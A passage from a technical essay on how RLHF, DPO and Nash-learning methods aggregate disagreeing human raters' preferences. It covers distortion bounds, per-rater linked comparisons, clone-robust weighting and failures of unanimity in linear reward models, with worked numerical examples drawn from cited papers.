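| Rater sharpness η | Chance of picking the worst response over the best | Unavoidable minimum, reached by NLHF | RLHF and DPO, at most |
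|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

Training on majority verdicts does not help by this measure. Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper bound for Copeland's rule as for Borda, and a lower bound close to η. They also show that any deterministic rule based on win rates rounded to a fixed precision has a distortion of at least about 5η/8 when η is large. NLHF can do better than these rules because it can randomise.

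The minimum comes from a population like the one with X and Y, but with Y replaced by a large number of responses that the majority values slightly above zero and the minority values at zero. If the minority is the right size, every win rate is 50 percent, so a method can only pick X by chance and will nearly always pick another response. As the majority's values shrink towards zero, with the minority shrinking to keep the win rates even, X becomes 2.53 times as good as the others at η = 5. If each rater makes several comparisons, a more sophisticated method might identify X. The bound still holds for RLHF, DPO, NLHF and any other method that gives no more than an equal share of the probability to a response that loses to every other response.

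To show that NLHF never does worse, Gölz and colleagues bound the logistic curve with straight lines. Write U(y) for the average utility of y. For any two responses,

win rate of y over z − 1/2 ≤ (η / 4) · U(y) − (σ(η) − 1/2) · U(z)

The first coefficient, η/4, is the slope of the curve at its steepest point, where the rater is indifferent. The second is the slope of the line from that point to the end of the curve, where the utility gap is largest. The curve never rises above the line with the first slope when the rater prefers y, or above the line with the second slope when the rater prefers z. Utilities are never negative, so the combined bound holds for both kinds of rater. Because the bound is linear, it also holds for their average.

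At η = 5, the right-hand side is 1.25 · U(y) − 0.493 · U(z). An NLHF policy wins at least half the time against any opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility. If y is the NLHF policy and z is that best policy, the left-hand side is at least zero, so the best policy's average utility is at most 1.25/0.493, or 2.53, times that of the NLHF policy.

The argument is weaker for Borda because the Borda winner can lose to the best response head to head, and is only certain to do at least as well as that response against the whole field. Gölz and colleagues therefore compare both responses with the field. Each comparison introduces a factor of 2.53, and the two multiplied together give 6.4. Alipour and Goyal reduce this to 5.07 by approximating the curve more closely.

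### When the policy has to stay near the reference

Gölz and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a fixed limit on the divergence and judge each method against the best policy within the limit. NLHF keeps the same bound. Its opponents in the game are the policies within the limit, including the best one, so the same proof applies. Each policy trained with a KL penalty is also optimal for some limit, so the guarantee extends to the usual form of training.

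RLHF and DPO can do exponentially worse as η grows. The construction has three responses, and at η = 5 it might look like this:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 percent of raters | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 percent of raters | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.19** | **0.03** | **0.97** |

Z is the best response, but the reference policy almost never produces it, and the KL limit is too tight to change that. Training can only move probability between X and Y, and X is more than six times as good. Suppose Z appears in the comparisons several hundred times as often as X or Y. The scores of X and Y then depend almost entirely on how often they beat Z. Y beats Z 3.6 percent of the time, because a few raters strongly favour it, and X beats Z 3.2 percent of the time. The fitted model therefore ranks Y above X, and RLHF moves nearly all the probability to Y.

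NLHF would choose X, because 71 percent of direct comparisons between X and Y favour X. At η = 10, with the minority's size adjusted, the same construction makes X more than 600 times as good as the response RLHF chooses. If developers draw the two responses in each pair in a correlated way rather than independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound, even for a fixed η. DPO has the same optimum in this setting, so it has the same problem.

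Nika Haghtalab, one of the researchers behind these results, also co-wrote a reply that is more favourable to RLHF. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) attributes the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses that raters compare and those that the reference policy produces. When rewards are clipped, meaning that the scores are capped, RLHF's distortion in a representative case is of order η · B, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions, so a thousandfold mismatch corresponds to a B of about 7. With no mismatch, the distortion is of order η, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

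This suggests that the exponential result reflects a problem with the data more than with RLHF itself. Developers largely avoid the problem when they draw the compared responses from the reference policy, as in the classic procedure, but may still face it with any method if they reuse old comparisons of other models' responses.

### Worst cases and ordinary data

Distortion describes the worst possible population of raters, and real raters may be nothing like it. With values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the summaries example has η = 4, for which the lowest distortion any method can guarantee is 2.07. Yet always producing the medium summary gives up only a quarter of the highest achievable average, a ratio of 1.33. The bounds also don't show which method does better on a particular dataset. For those summaries, DPO at β = 0.1 achieves an average utility of 1.21, while NLHF without a penalty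 achieves 1, although NLHF has the better guarantee.

Because distortion is a ratio, it can also be large when little is at stake. Alipour and Goyal show that the distortion of random dictatorship grows in proportion to the number of responses. Suppose every rater values one of 100 responses at 0.01 and the rest at zero. At η = 5 their first choices are almost random, so random dictatorship picks that response about 1 percent of the time. The ratio is about 95, but the average rater loses less than 0.01.

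The more serious doubt is whether raters waver when they care little, as all the finite bounds assume. Many people may have slight but perfectly steady preferences, such as always choosing the shorter answer without minding much. The model would treat such a preference as strong. If the five raters behave like this, the win rates go back to 60, 60 and 100 percent, and the comparisons again fail to separate the two sets of values at the start of this section. The bounds also assume that all raters are equally sharp.

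Shirali and colleagues offer some evidence that the targets differ outside constructed examples. They took a survey question in which the Pew Research Center asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, and estimated how Republicans, Democrats and others valued each of the four answers. The answer with the highest Borda score was only the second or third choice of each group, while the answer with the highest average utility was the one Republicans liked best. This was one selected question, and the estimated utilities depend on an assumed choice model.

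They also trained Llama 3 8B on comparisons from three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and mid-length text. When a randomly chosen type labelled each comparison, a separate reward model agreed with the true average utility on 89.6 percent of test pairs, and DPO's implicit scores agreed on 67.4 percent. They then repeated the training with labels on which all three types agreed, and a loss designed for such labels. Agreement with the true average utility rose to 93.9 percent for the reward model and 71.7 percent for DPO. Disagreement among raters therefore seems to have lowered both methods' scores by about four points, while the 22-point gap between them stayed the same.

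## The case for recording who gave each rating

Suppose half the raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50 to 50, and B is a natural compromise because everyone ranks it second. In a second population, half the raters rank the responses A, C, B and half rank them B, C, A. Every pair again splits 50 to 50, but the natural compromise is now C. RLHF, DPO and NLHF treat both populations as the same three-way tie, because their training data don't show which comparisons came from the same person.

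Two answers from the same rater would be enough to tell the two populations apart. Everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the first population, but prefers C to B in the second.

Some researchers therefore blame the anonymous pooling of ratings more than the choice of voting rule. *The Sign Estimator*, a 2026 paper, argues that standard pooling gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. DPO and an unrestricted reward model minimise the same loss on anonymous comparisons, but keeping track of raters creates a new difference between these two training routes. Shirali and colleagues prove that when several known types of rater label the same items, a direct loss that aims at average utility must ignore every item on which the types disagree. Separate reward models for each type can use those items too.

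Some information about who gave each rating already exists. Each ranking by InstructGPT's contractors contained at least six comparisons by one person, but the loss adds them up as though different people had made them.

### What a second answer adds

Halpern and colleagues survey theoretical results on this question from two papers, *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) and *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026). Both papers find that one comparison per rater is not enough for goals that take inequality into account, and that two per rater can reveal the whole distribution of preferences under certain assumptions.

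Ge and colleagues describe each response by a list of d numbers, such as its length and formality, and each rater by d weights, written θ. The rater's value for a response is the weighted sum of its numbers. If q is the difference between two responses, the rater prefers the first when θ · q is positive. Now ask one rater about many random differences q. Average them, counting q itself when the rater says yes and zero when the rater says no. By symmetry the result points along θ:

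average of (answer × q) = c · θ

where c depends only on d, and equals 1/π when d is 2. Asking a large population one question each therefore gives the population's average weights, and those give the average utility of any response.

This is compatible with the proof that anonymous comparisons can't reveal average utility, because that proof allowed some raters to care less about everything. Ge and colleagues rule this out by giving every rater's weights the same total length. A rater who hardly cares about one difference must then care about another, and questions about other differences will show which.

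Even with equal lengths, one answer per rater is not enough to measure spread. Suppose half the raters in one population want long answers and half want short ones, while in another population half want formal answers and half want informal ones. Any single question splits both populations evenly. A developer who wants to avoid dividing people, for instance by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from average utility, needs to know which population it is. Asking each rater two questions about length would help. Raters in the first population would give the same answer both times, while those in the second would choose based on slight differences in formality, so their two answers would match only about half the time.

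Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the entire distribution of weights. Single answers determine the odd moments of the distribution, such as its average. The even moments, such as its variance, break down into products of two odd terms, and pairs of answers from the same rater determine those products.

The proof assumes that the developer can ask about a difference in any direction. Repeating one question is less informative. In the earlier example with X and Y, about a fifth of raters valued X far more and the rest slightly preferred Y, which made the win rate even. If each rater judges that pair twice, 31 percent pick X both times and 31 percent pick Y both times, so the data don't show which response has the higher average. A third answer is needed to show this, because 24 percent then pick X all three times and 19 percent pick Y all three times.

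Asking raters how strongly they prefer a response can replace the second comparison. Ge and colleagues show that one answer per rater is enough to identify the whole distribution if it records whether the preference exceeds a fixed strength. Many developers already collect such answers. The result assumes that "much better" means the same gap in value to every rater, which is doubtful. Halpern and colleagues mention that a rater's choice of the best of three responses and the time the rater takes to decide also give information. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that some apparent disagreement may come from forms that make raters choose when they would rather not.

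### Correcting DPO with linked comparisons

Shirali and colleagues use linked comparisons to improve DPO itself. Call the gap the amount by which a rater values one response above another. The win rate is the average of σ(gap) over raters, but DPO fits it as if it were σ(average gap). Since the logistic curve bends, these differ whenever raters do. A Taylor expansion gives a better approximation:

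win rate ≈ σ(average gap) + ½ · σ''(average gap) · variance of the gap

where σ'' is the curve's second derivative. Ordinary DPO drops the last term.

To account for the variance among raters, a developer has to estimate it. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method that minimises a sum of losses over anonymous comparisons can do so, because such a sum depends on the raters only through the win rates. With pairs of comparisons by the same person, the developer can train a second model to predict how likely a random rater is to make two given choices. Entering the same choice twice gives the average squared choice probability. Subtracting the squared win rate leaves the variance of the choice probabilities, and dividing that by the squared slope of the logistic curve gives an estimate of the variance of the raters' reward gaps. Nobody has to judge a pair twice, because the second model generalises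 from pairs of different comparisons.

The researchers tested this in a simulation with 40 possible responses arranged in a circle and three equally common types of rater. DPO favoured responses in the middle of the three types' favourites, although responses on either side had higher average utility. The corrected version favoured the two sides, and this preference was stronger when they gave the extra term more weight than the theory recommends.

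The correction works less well when a few raters feel very strongly. In the earlier case, nine raters in ten slightly prefer a response and the tenth finds it offensive. The average gap is −0.6, but DPO fits a gap of +0.24. With the correction, training from equal scores reaches +0.28, slightly further from the truth. The method estimates the variance of the gaps at about 0.6 instead of the true 10.9, because the tenth rater's choices would look almost the same if the response were merely bad. Given the true variance, the corrected formula would yield −0.14, which at least has the right sign. So linked comparisons help DPO with moderate differences between raters, but less with the extreme ones that make average utility attractive as a goal.

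### When every type labels every item

Shirali and colleagues then ask what a direct method could do with much better data, in which there are n equally common types of rater and one member of each type judges every pair of responses. They look for a consistent loss, meaning that minimizing it with enough data yields the policy that maximizes average utility minus the KL penalty.

One exists, and it uses only the pairs on which all n raters agree. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a type chooses y over z, divided by the chance that it chooses z, is exp(gap). Multiplying these ratios across types adds up the gaps, so

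P(all choose y, given that all agree) = σ(n · average gap)

The loss for a unanimous pair is therefore the usual DPO term with the difference in implicit scores multiplied by n, and pairs on which the raters disagree contribute nothing to the loss.

In the example of the three summaries, medium narrowly beats short in individual comparisons, although short has the higher average utility. All three types of rater choose short 6.9 percent of the time, and all three choose medium 2.5 percent of the time. When all three agree, short therefore wins 73 percent of the time, which is σ(1) and corresponds to a gap of 1. Dividing that gap by three, the number of types, gives one third, which is the difference between the average utilities of 1.33 for short and 1 for medium.

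The unanimous method leaves 91 percent of the pairs unused, but the loss of precision here is smaller than that figure suggests. By the usual large-sample formula, it needs about 1.7 times as much data to be as precise as estimating each type's gap separately from all the labels and averaging the results. This ratio rises quickly with more types or stronger conflict. With ten types that all choose at random, it is about 51. For A and B in the five-rater example, with the first set of values from the previous section and a sharpness of 5, it is nearly 300, and the five raters all choose A only about once in 93,000 tries.

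This drawback did not show up in the previous section's language model experiment because Shirali and colleagues simulated the raters. For each pair, they kept drawing new choices from all three types of rater until the choices agreed, but real raters would not tolerate being asked about the same pair over and over.

Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss can learn from the disagreements when there are more than three types of rater. The result assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the loss depends on the responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference policy. The proof considers how each pattern of labels raises or lowers the score gap. At the right policy, these effects must cancel on average, whatever the raters' choice probabilities are.

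Suppose there are four types of rater. One is almost certain to choose y and another is equally certain to choose z, so their gaps cancel in the average and every pattern of labels contains a disagreement. If just one type wavers, only two patterns occur, and balancing them fixes the ratio between their pushes. If two types waver, pushes in those ratios cancel only when the two types disagree exactly as often as they agree. But if each chooses y 80 percent of the time, they agree 68 percent of the time. Only pushes of zero cancel in every such case, which means the loss ignores the disagreements.

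The first-order correction is not covered by the theorem because it uses a second model, but it is only approximate. A direct method of this kind must therefore either be inconsistent or discard most of its data.

### Fitting a reward for each type

Reward models avoid this problem because the developer can undo the logistic function's nonlinearity for each type of rater before averaging. The developer fits a separate reward model to each type's labels with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which uses every comparison, and then averages the scores. The types don't have to judge the same pairs. The developer can then use reinforcement learning to train the policy on the average.

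Shirali and colleagues suggest a variant without reinforcement learning, which uses the averaged scores to relabel a dataset of comparisons and then trains on the new labels with DPO. This works because the new labels follow a single set of scores, so training no longer involves conflicting preferences from different raters.

The theorem rules out doing everything in one step, with one policy and one loss, which is not quite the same as ruling out DPO. A developer could also run DPO once for each type of rater and average the implicit scores. The policy with the highest average utility is, after rescaling, the geometric mean of the separate policies. But the single step is much of DPO's appeal, so the result still counts against DPO.

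To use a separate reward model for each type of rater, a developer with ten types must train and store ten models, and each needs enough labels to be accurate. The developer must also know which type each rater belongs to. Shirali and colleagues mention questionnaires as one way to find out, but the relevant facts may be things like income or politics, which raters might not want to share. A random identifier is enough to link a rater's comparisons, though a long record of someone's choices can reveal a lot about them.

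Knowing the types also doesn't help much if each rater's ranking never varies, because recording who gave each rating reveals strength of preference only when something in the ratings reflects it. If the five raters are this consistent, the unanimous loss provides no information about A, because every comparison involving A splits three to two. Separate reward models, with a small penalty to keep the scores finite, give A, B and C scores of s, 0 and −s for the raters who like brevity, and −s, s and 0 for those who like detail. The weighted averages are 0.2s, 0.4s and −0.6s, so B comes first, as it does under Borda, even if the second set of values is the true one and A has the higher average utility.

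### Inferring the disagreement

If nobody knows the raters' types, an algorithm can try to infer them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes versions of DPO that do this by expectation-maximisation, and Chidambaram and colleagues proposed one such method. Training starts with several policies, one for each supposed type, and then alternates between two steps. The first step estimates how likely each rater is to belong to each type, based on how well that type's policy predicts the rater's choices. The second step retrains each policy, giving more weight to the raters who probably belong to its type.

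The success of inferring a rater's type from their labels depends on how many labels the rater gives. Suppose the policy for one type gives each of a rater's choices a probability of 80 percent, and the policy for another type gives each a probability of 40 percent. If the two types start out equally likely, the chance that the rater belongs to the first is 67 percent after one label and 97 percent after five. Shirali and colleagues add that the procedure is complex, is not guaranteed to succeed, and needs further assumptions before the types are identifiable. Chidambaram and colleagues argue that binary comparisons are not enough to identify the types and that raters should give three-way preferences.

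The same kind of algorithm can instead treat disagreement as error. *RE-PO* (2025) assumes that each comparison has one correct answer and estimates how reliable each rater is. It alternates between judging which labels are probably correct and setting each rater's reliability to the average confidence in that rater's labels. Among the five raters, the two who like detail contradict the majority on two pairs out of three, so RE-PO would probably rate them as unreliable and discount their votes. Discounting them helps if they are careless but is unfair if they simply want longer answers, and a record of who gave each rating isn't enough to tell which is true.

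Other methods represent disagreement without sorting raters into types. Halpern and colleagues describe pairwise calibrated rewards, a 2025 method that fits a small set of weighted reward functions to the observed win rates. If 80 percent of raters prefer one response, functions with 80 percent of the total weight should prefer it too. For the five raters, a function with 60 percent of the weight would rank A, B, C, and another with 40 percent would rank B, C, A. No other mixture of rankings matches all three win rates, but in other cases several mixtures can fit. The two populations at the start of this section have identical win rates, so the method could produce either one from the other's data.

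Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a distribution of possible scores instead of one number. The predicted win rate of A over B is the chance that a score drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. This method can also match the five raters' votes, which single scores could not. If A scores 1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, while B always scores 0 and C always scores −0.5, then A beats B and C 60 percent of the time each, and B always beats C.

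The wide spread shows that A is divisive, so a cautious developer could penalise A and choose B. But the spread doesn't show which response has the higher average utility, because the votes determine only the order of the scores. Moving A's lower score from −1 to −3 changes no win rate but lowers A's average from 0.2 to −0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues present the method mainly as a way to detect that important information is missing from the data, such as the raters' identities or differences in the instructions they followed. DPO has no obvious counterpart, since a policy gives each response only one probability and hence one implicit score.

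### Serving several types

A developer who has separate scores for each group still has to decide how to use them. One option is to average them. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead trains the policy to maximise the average reward of the worst-off group. Chidambaram and colleagues aim to limit a form of worst-case regret, where a group's regret is the gap between the best outcome it could have had and the one it gets.

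These goals can lead to very different policies. The table shows how often each goal's policy would produce A rather than B, given the two sets of values from the previous section and no KL penalty.

| Goal | First set of values | Second set of values |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | 0% | 100% |
| Highest utility for the worst-off group | 45% | 18% |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 9% | 82% |

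In the second set, the raters who like detail get little from any of the responses. The max-min policy therefore mostly produces B, although A is worth far more to the other group. Like any rule that favors the worst-off group, it also depends on where each group's scale starts. If the developer added 1 to every value for the raters who like detail, the policy would always produce A. Using regret instead avoids this problem because the added constant cancels out, but the two groups' values must still be in the same units.

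A set of calibrated rewards allows more choices. Halpern and colleagues list several: show the user more than one answer, write a consensus answer, let the user pick the reward function that suits them, or draw a reward function at random each time. For the five raters, drawing at random amounts to the random dictatorship described earlier.

Personalisation goes furthest, by giving each user their own policy. In the first set of values, giving A to those who like brevity and B to the others yields an average utility of 0.76, compared with 0.70 for the best single response. In the second set, it yields 0.72 instead of 0.64. Few users supply enough comparisons to train a reward model from scratch. The methods that Halpern and colleagues survey therefore learn a few reward components from everyone and estimate only the weight each user gives them, which may take just a handful of choices. Small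 add-on modules can then adapt a shared language model to the user.

Personalisation removes the conflict over answer length, because giving one person a short answer doesn't affect anyone else's. It is less attractive on political or factual questions. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalised models may narrow the information people see and reinforce the views they already hold, and cite calls to limit personalisation. Shirali and colleagues think a single policy may be better where a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Personalisation also extends the privacy problem from paid raters to every user, since the system has to keep some profile of each.

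Developers who deploy a single policy have to decide how much weight to give each group. In the first set of values, B has the higher average unless the raters who like brevity get more than 91 percent of the weight. In the second set, A does unless the raters who like detail get more than 82 percent. If the averages were closer, a smaller change in the weights would reverse their order. Weighting each type equally is also different from weighting each person equally. If types are weighted equally, dividing one type into two would double its influence.

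Anonymous pooling also involves this choice, because it weights each group by the number of comparisons it happened to supply. For the college applicant chatbot, this gives most of the weight to students from well-off families. If the developers had recorded family income, they could instead weight low-income applicants by their share of the students the service is meant to reach, or give them more weight because the information about grants matters more to them.

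## How model responses differ from candidates on a ballot

Training results depend on how often each response appears in the comparisons, as well as on how many comparisons each group of raters supplies. In an election, the ballot lists every candidate once and all voters judge the same short list. A language model can write an enormous number of responses to a prompt, and raters see only the few that developers sample. The Borda theorem still applies, but a response's Borda score is its average win rate against the sampled responses it is compared with, so the same raters can produce different winners if the sampling changes.

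### How the sample decides the winner

In the five-rater example, suppose C makes up a share c of the sampled responses, and A and B each make up half of the rest. Developers draw the two responses in each pair independently. A response that meets a copy of itself counts as winning half the time. The Borda scores are then

A: 0.5 · (1 − c)/2 + 0.6 · (1 − c)/2 + 0.6 · c = 0.55 + 0.05c

B: 0.4 · (1 − c)/2 + 0.5 · (1 − c)/2 + 1 · c = 0.45 + 0.55c

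A has a higher fitted score than B when 0.1 is greater than 0.5c, where c is C's share of the samples. This happens when C makes up less than 20 percent of the samples. Above 20 percent, B scores higher. When C's share is 10 percent, A leads B by 0.21, and at β = 0.1 training increases the ratio of A's probability to B's about eightfold. When all three are equally common, B leads by 0.31.

The comparison between A and B depends only on C's share. A's win rate is 10 points higher than B's against either A or B, so the split between those two has no effect. Against C, A's win rate is 40 points lower than B's.

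In the classic procedure, developers sample responses from the reference policy, so c is roughly the fraction of its responses that are clumsily written. If developers improved the reference policy until that fraction fell below a fifth, training would switch from favouring the thorough answer to favouring the short one, even though the raters' preferences had not changed.

Sampling can reverse two responses only if each of them does better than the other against some rivals, which disagreement among raters makes possible.

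Shirali and colleagues give an example in which a small change in how often one response is sampled changes which response DPO favours. Half the raters value three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. Developers sample the first two equally often. When the third response's share rises from 2 to 4 percent, DPO switches from favouring the second response to favouring the first. (Solving for the switch point gives about 3.7 percent.) The second response has the higher average utility, 5 against 4.5, and collecting more comparisons would not reverse the switch.

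The switch in this example has little effect, since the first response beats the second 49.8 percent of the time and their Borda scores are almost equal on both sides of the switch. DPO would raise the two responses by nearly the same amount in either case.

Survey data suggest that such reversals are fairly common but far from universal. For the Pew question about electric vehicles, Shirali and colleagues calculated Borda scores with the four answers sampled equally often. They then moved a fifth of the samples from some answers to others, and a different answer came first. When they repeated this for 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys, changing the sampling altered the order of the answers for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. In half the cases where the order could change, moving less than 23 percent of the samples was enough to change it.

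The order held for four questions in five, but these questions have a handful of fixed answers. An open-ended prompt has many more possible competing responses, which probably gives the order more chances to reverse.

### Many versions of the same answer

Samples from a language model also tend to cluster around a few kinds of answer, each of which can appear in many wordings, as Halpern and colleagues point out. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to detect. The number of versions of an answer in the data depends at least as much on sampling and filtering as on what people want.

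Each paraphrase counts as another rival in the Borda score, so adding paraphrases of a response can make it lose. Suppose the sample contains one A, one C and four paraphrases of B that raters treat as interchangeable. C's share of the sample is then one sixth, below the 20 percent threshold, so A wins. B's lead depends on C, and the extra versions of B make C rarer. Someone who wanted the model to give thorough answers (B) would therefore do better to add more clumsy ones (C) than more versions of B.

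Voting theorists call the property that Borda lacks here independence of clones. Nicolaus Tideman introduced it in 1987, and it requires that adding a duplicate of a candidate should not change who wins. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt it to responses that are similar but not identical. Their version starts from a measure of distance between responses, such as the distance between their embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents texts. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance δ, there is some distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one has two results:

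- The new response and its near-copy get scores within δ of each other.
- No existing response's score moves by more than δ.

The definition assumes that the data contain enough comparisons to match the raters' true win rates, so an extra response doesn't add information just by increasing the number of labels. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit, with a small penalty on large scores, does not satisfy the definition.

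### Weighting responses by how distinctive they are

Their remedy keeps the logistic loss but gives crowded responses less weight. Imagine the space of all possible responses and pick a point in it at random. The weight w(y) is the chance that y is the nearest sampled response to that point. Each comparison between y and z then adds

−w(y) · w(z) · log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

to the total. Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with a square whose sides have length 1 and three responses at its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). A fourth response then appears at (0.9, 1), close to the third.

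| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The two neighbours together have a weight of 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 one of them had alone. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this fit is robust to approximate clones, provided that no rater's values change too sharply between nearby responses. The fit ranks responses by a weighted Borda score, in which each rival counts in proportion to its weight. The weights don't require a separate reward model, so a developer could also apply them to DPO's loss.

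The new response takes almost all of the old one's weight, though, instead of sharing it. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) object to this in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*. As the fourth response approached the corner, the original's weight would fall towards zero, but if the two coincided exactly, each would get 0.19. This jump doesn't affect the robustness proof, because the proof assumes exact win rates, and with those it hardly matters which of two near-copies gets the weight. With real data it could matter a good deal, because a copy judged by one person might displace a response judged by hundreds, and someone could create such copies on purpose.

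Berriaud and Wattenhofer designed smoother weights, mainly for combining similar tasks in AI benchmarks, and found that some reasonable requirements conflict. Suppose three nearly identical items share half the total weight. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, it seems natural to give the third a quarter and the other two an eighth each. If all three are equally far apart, each should get a sixth. Both arrangements are possible however close together the three items are, so a scheme that follows this logic sometimes gives near-identical items very different weights. Their weights avoid this by letting a cluster's total weight change slightly when a copy is added, without affecting distant items.

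All of these schemes need someone to supply the measure of distance. In the five-rater example, weighting makes the result depend on how much of the response space lies nearest to a clumsy answer, rather than on how often developers sampled clumsy answers. If that share is less than a fifth, A wins, and otherwise B does. As Halpern and colleagues put it, the developer no longer has to find duplicates but has to specify "when responses count as close".

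An ordinary text embedding may be a poor guide to how much a difference between responses matters to people. Two medical answers that differ by one digit in a dose are close as texts, but raters who notice the digit will value them very differently. The volume of a region is also hard to interpret when most points in the embedding space correspond to no text, so I would not expect it to track how much a difference matters either.

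Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who valued food, art and romance differently. With the standard loss, descriptions about romance had the highest average score at first, but descriptions about art did after the researchers added near-duplicates to the data. With the weighted loss, the average scores stayed about the same. Each description appeared in only one comparison, so the method worked here with far less data than the theory assumes.

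The researchers stress that this is one constructed case and does not show how common the problem is. Real answers to such a prompt may well cover several topics at once. The researchers also suggest grouping similar responses before training, which would give each group more comparisons, although some groups could still be near-duplicates.

### Near-copies in a maximal lottery

Switching from Borda to a majority rule solves only part of the problem. Halpern and colleagues note that adding an exact copy of a response does not affect maximal lotteries, but adding a near-copy can change them, however close it is to the original.

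Suppose 51 of 100 raters prefer X to Y, so the lottery always picks X. Now add X′, which is X with one awkward phrase corrected. Of the 100 raters, 49 rank the responses X′, X, Y, another 49 rank them Y, X′, X, and the last two dislike the correction enough to rank them X, Y, X′. X still beats Y by 51 to 49, but Y beats X′ by 51 to 49, and X′ beats X by 98 to 2. With these margins, the lottery picks Y 96 percent of the time and each version of X 2 percent of the time, so adding a small correction that 98 raters preferred shifts almost all of the probability from X to Y.

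The example works only if X and Y are nearly tied and raters are sure about a trivial difference between X and X′. If most raters chose between X and X′ almost at random, the margin between them would be small and Y would gain much less, and if X′ were an exact copy of X, Y would gain nothing.

### One function for every response

A reward model uses the same network weights to score every response, so training on preferences for one response can change another's score, whereas adding votes for one candidate in an election does not directly change another candidate's total. The model's ranking may therefore no longer match the Borda count ranking, even among responses that raters compared.

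*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* studies the simplest case, which its authors call linear social choice. The score is a weighted sum of the response's features, φ(y), with adjustable weights θ:

r(y) = θ · φ(y)

This describes a reward model in which developers freeze a pretrained network and train only a final layer on top of it. The paper assumes that each rater also ranks responses by some weighted sum, so the model could reproduce any single rater's ranking perfectly.

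A weighted sum of two features can rank ten responses in at most 90 of the 3,628,800 possible orders. Common voting rules, including Borda, can produce an order that no choice of weights would give.

The paper shows that under this restriction the usual fit can violate unanimity, a weak requirement that every standard voting rule satisfies in an ordinary election. Borda satisfies it because, if everyone prefers one response to another, the first wins at least as often as the second against every rival. The violation can occur with the Bradley-Terry loss and a wide class of other convex losses, including the hinge loss common in machine learning.

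A version of the paper's example shows how it happens. Let the first feature measure detail and the second friendliness, and take three responses with these features:

- P: (2, 1)
- Q: (1, 1)
- R: (0, 0)

Three of five raters like detail and friendliness equally and rank three responses P, Q, R. The other two dislike detail, do not care about friendliness, and rank the responses R, Q, P, so the raters split 60 to 40 on every pair. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores for P, Q and R are 0.54, 0.27 and 0, and the only weights that produce them are 0.27 for detail and zero for friendliness. For these three responses, scores based on detail alone fit the votes as well as any other scores can.

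We now add a near-copy of each response. The copy of R, at (−0.01, 0.02), is slightly friendlier and slightly less detailed than R. All five raters prefer it to R. For the three who like both qualities, the added friendliness outweighs the lost detail, and the other two prefer less detail. But the extra comparisons hardly change the best weights, which still reward detail and almost ignore friendliness, so the copy scores below R. The unanimous votes push the weights in the right direction, but only very weakly, because the two responses have such similar features that even a large change in the weights would barely separate their scores.

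Training on majority verdicts does not solve this. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that any linear method that uses only the winner of each majority contest must sometimes violate unanimity. In the proof, the majority verdicts form an order that no weighted sum can produce. The method must therefore return a different order, and for any order it returns, some group of raters with the same majority verdicts unanimously rejects part of it. Even the Kemeny rule can violate unanimity when restricted to rankings that a weighted sum can produce. The paper's own rule avoids the problem only by requiring the ranking to satisfy unanimous preferences.

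### A failure with only one rater

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) reduces the problem to an example with one rater and three responses, in which the weight vector θ has length at most 1. With numbers chosen for convenience, the rater values the two features in the ratio 0.5 to 1, and the responses are S at (1, 0), T at (−0.1, 0.1) and U at (0, 0). Their values are 0.5, 0.05 and 0, so the rater ranks them S, T, U.

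A θ of approximately (0.998, 0.055) minimises the Bradley-Terry loss. The table compares it with a θ that points in the rater's own direction, which one might expect to be best.

| | Rater's own direction | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Score of S | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Score of T | 0.04 | −0.09 |
| Score of U | 0 | 0 |
| Loss on S over T | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Loss on S over U | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Loss on T over U | 0.67 | 0.74 |
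| **Total loss** | **1.68** | **1.34** |

The rater's own direction gets every comparison right, but the logistic loss also falls as the gaps between correctly ordered responses widen. Turning θ towards the first feature widens S's lead over T and U, which lowers the loss by 0.40. It also puts T below U, but this adds only 0.07 because T and U are so close together that no allowed θ can separate them by much.

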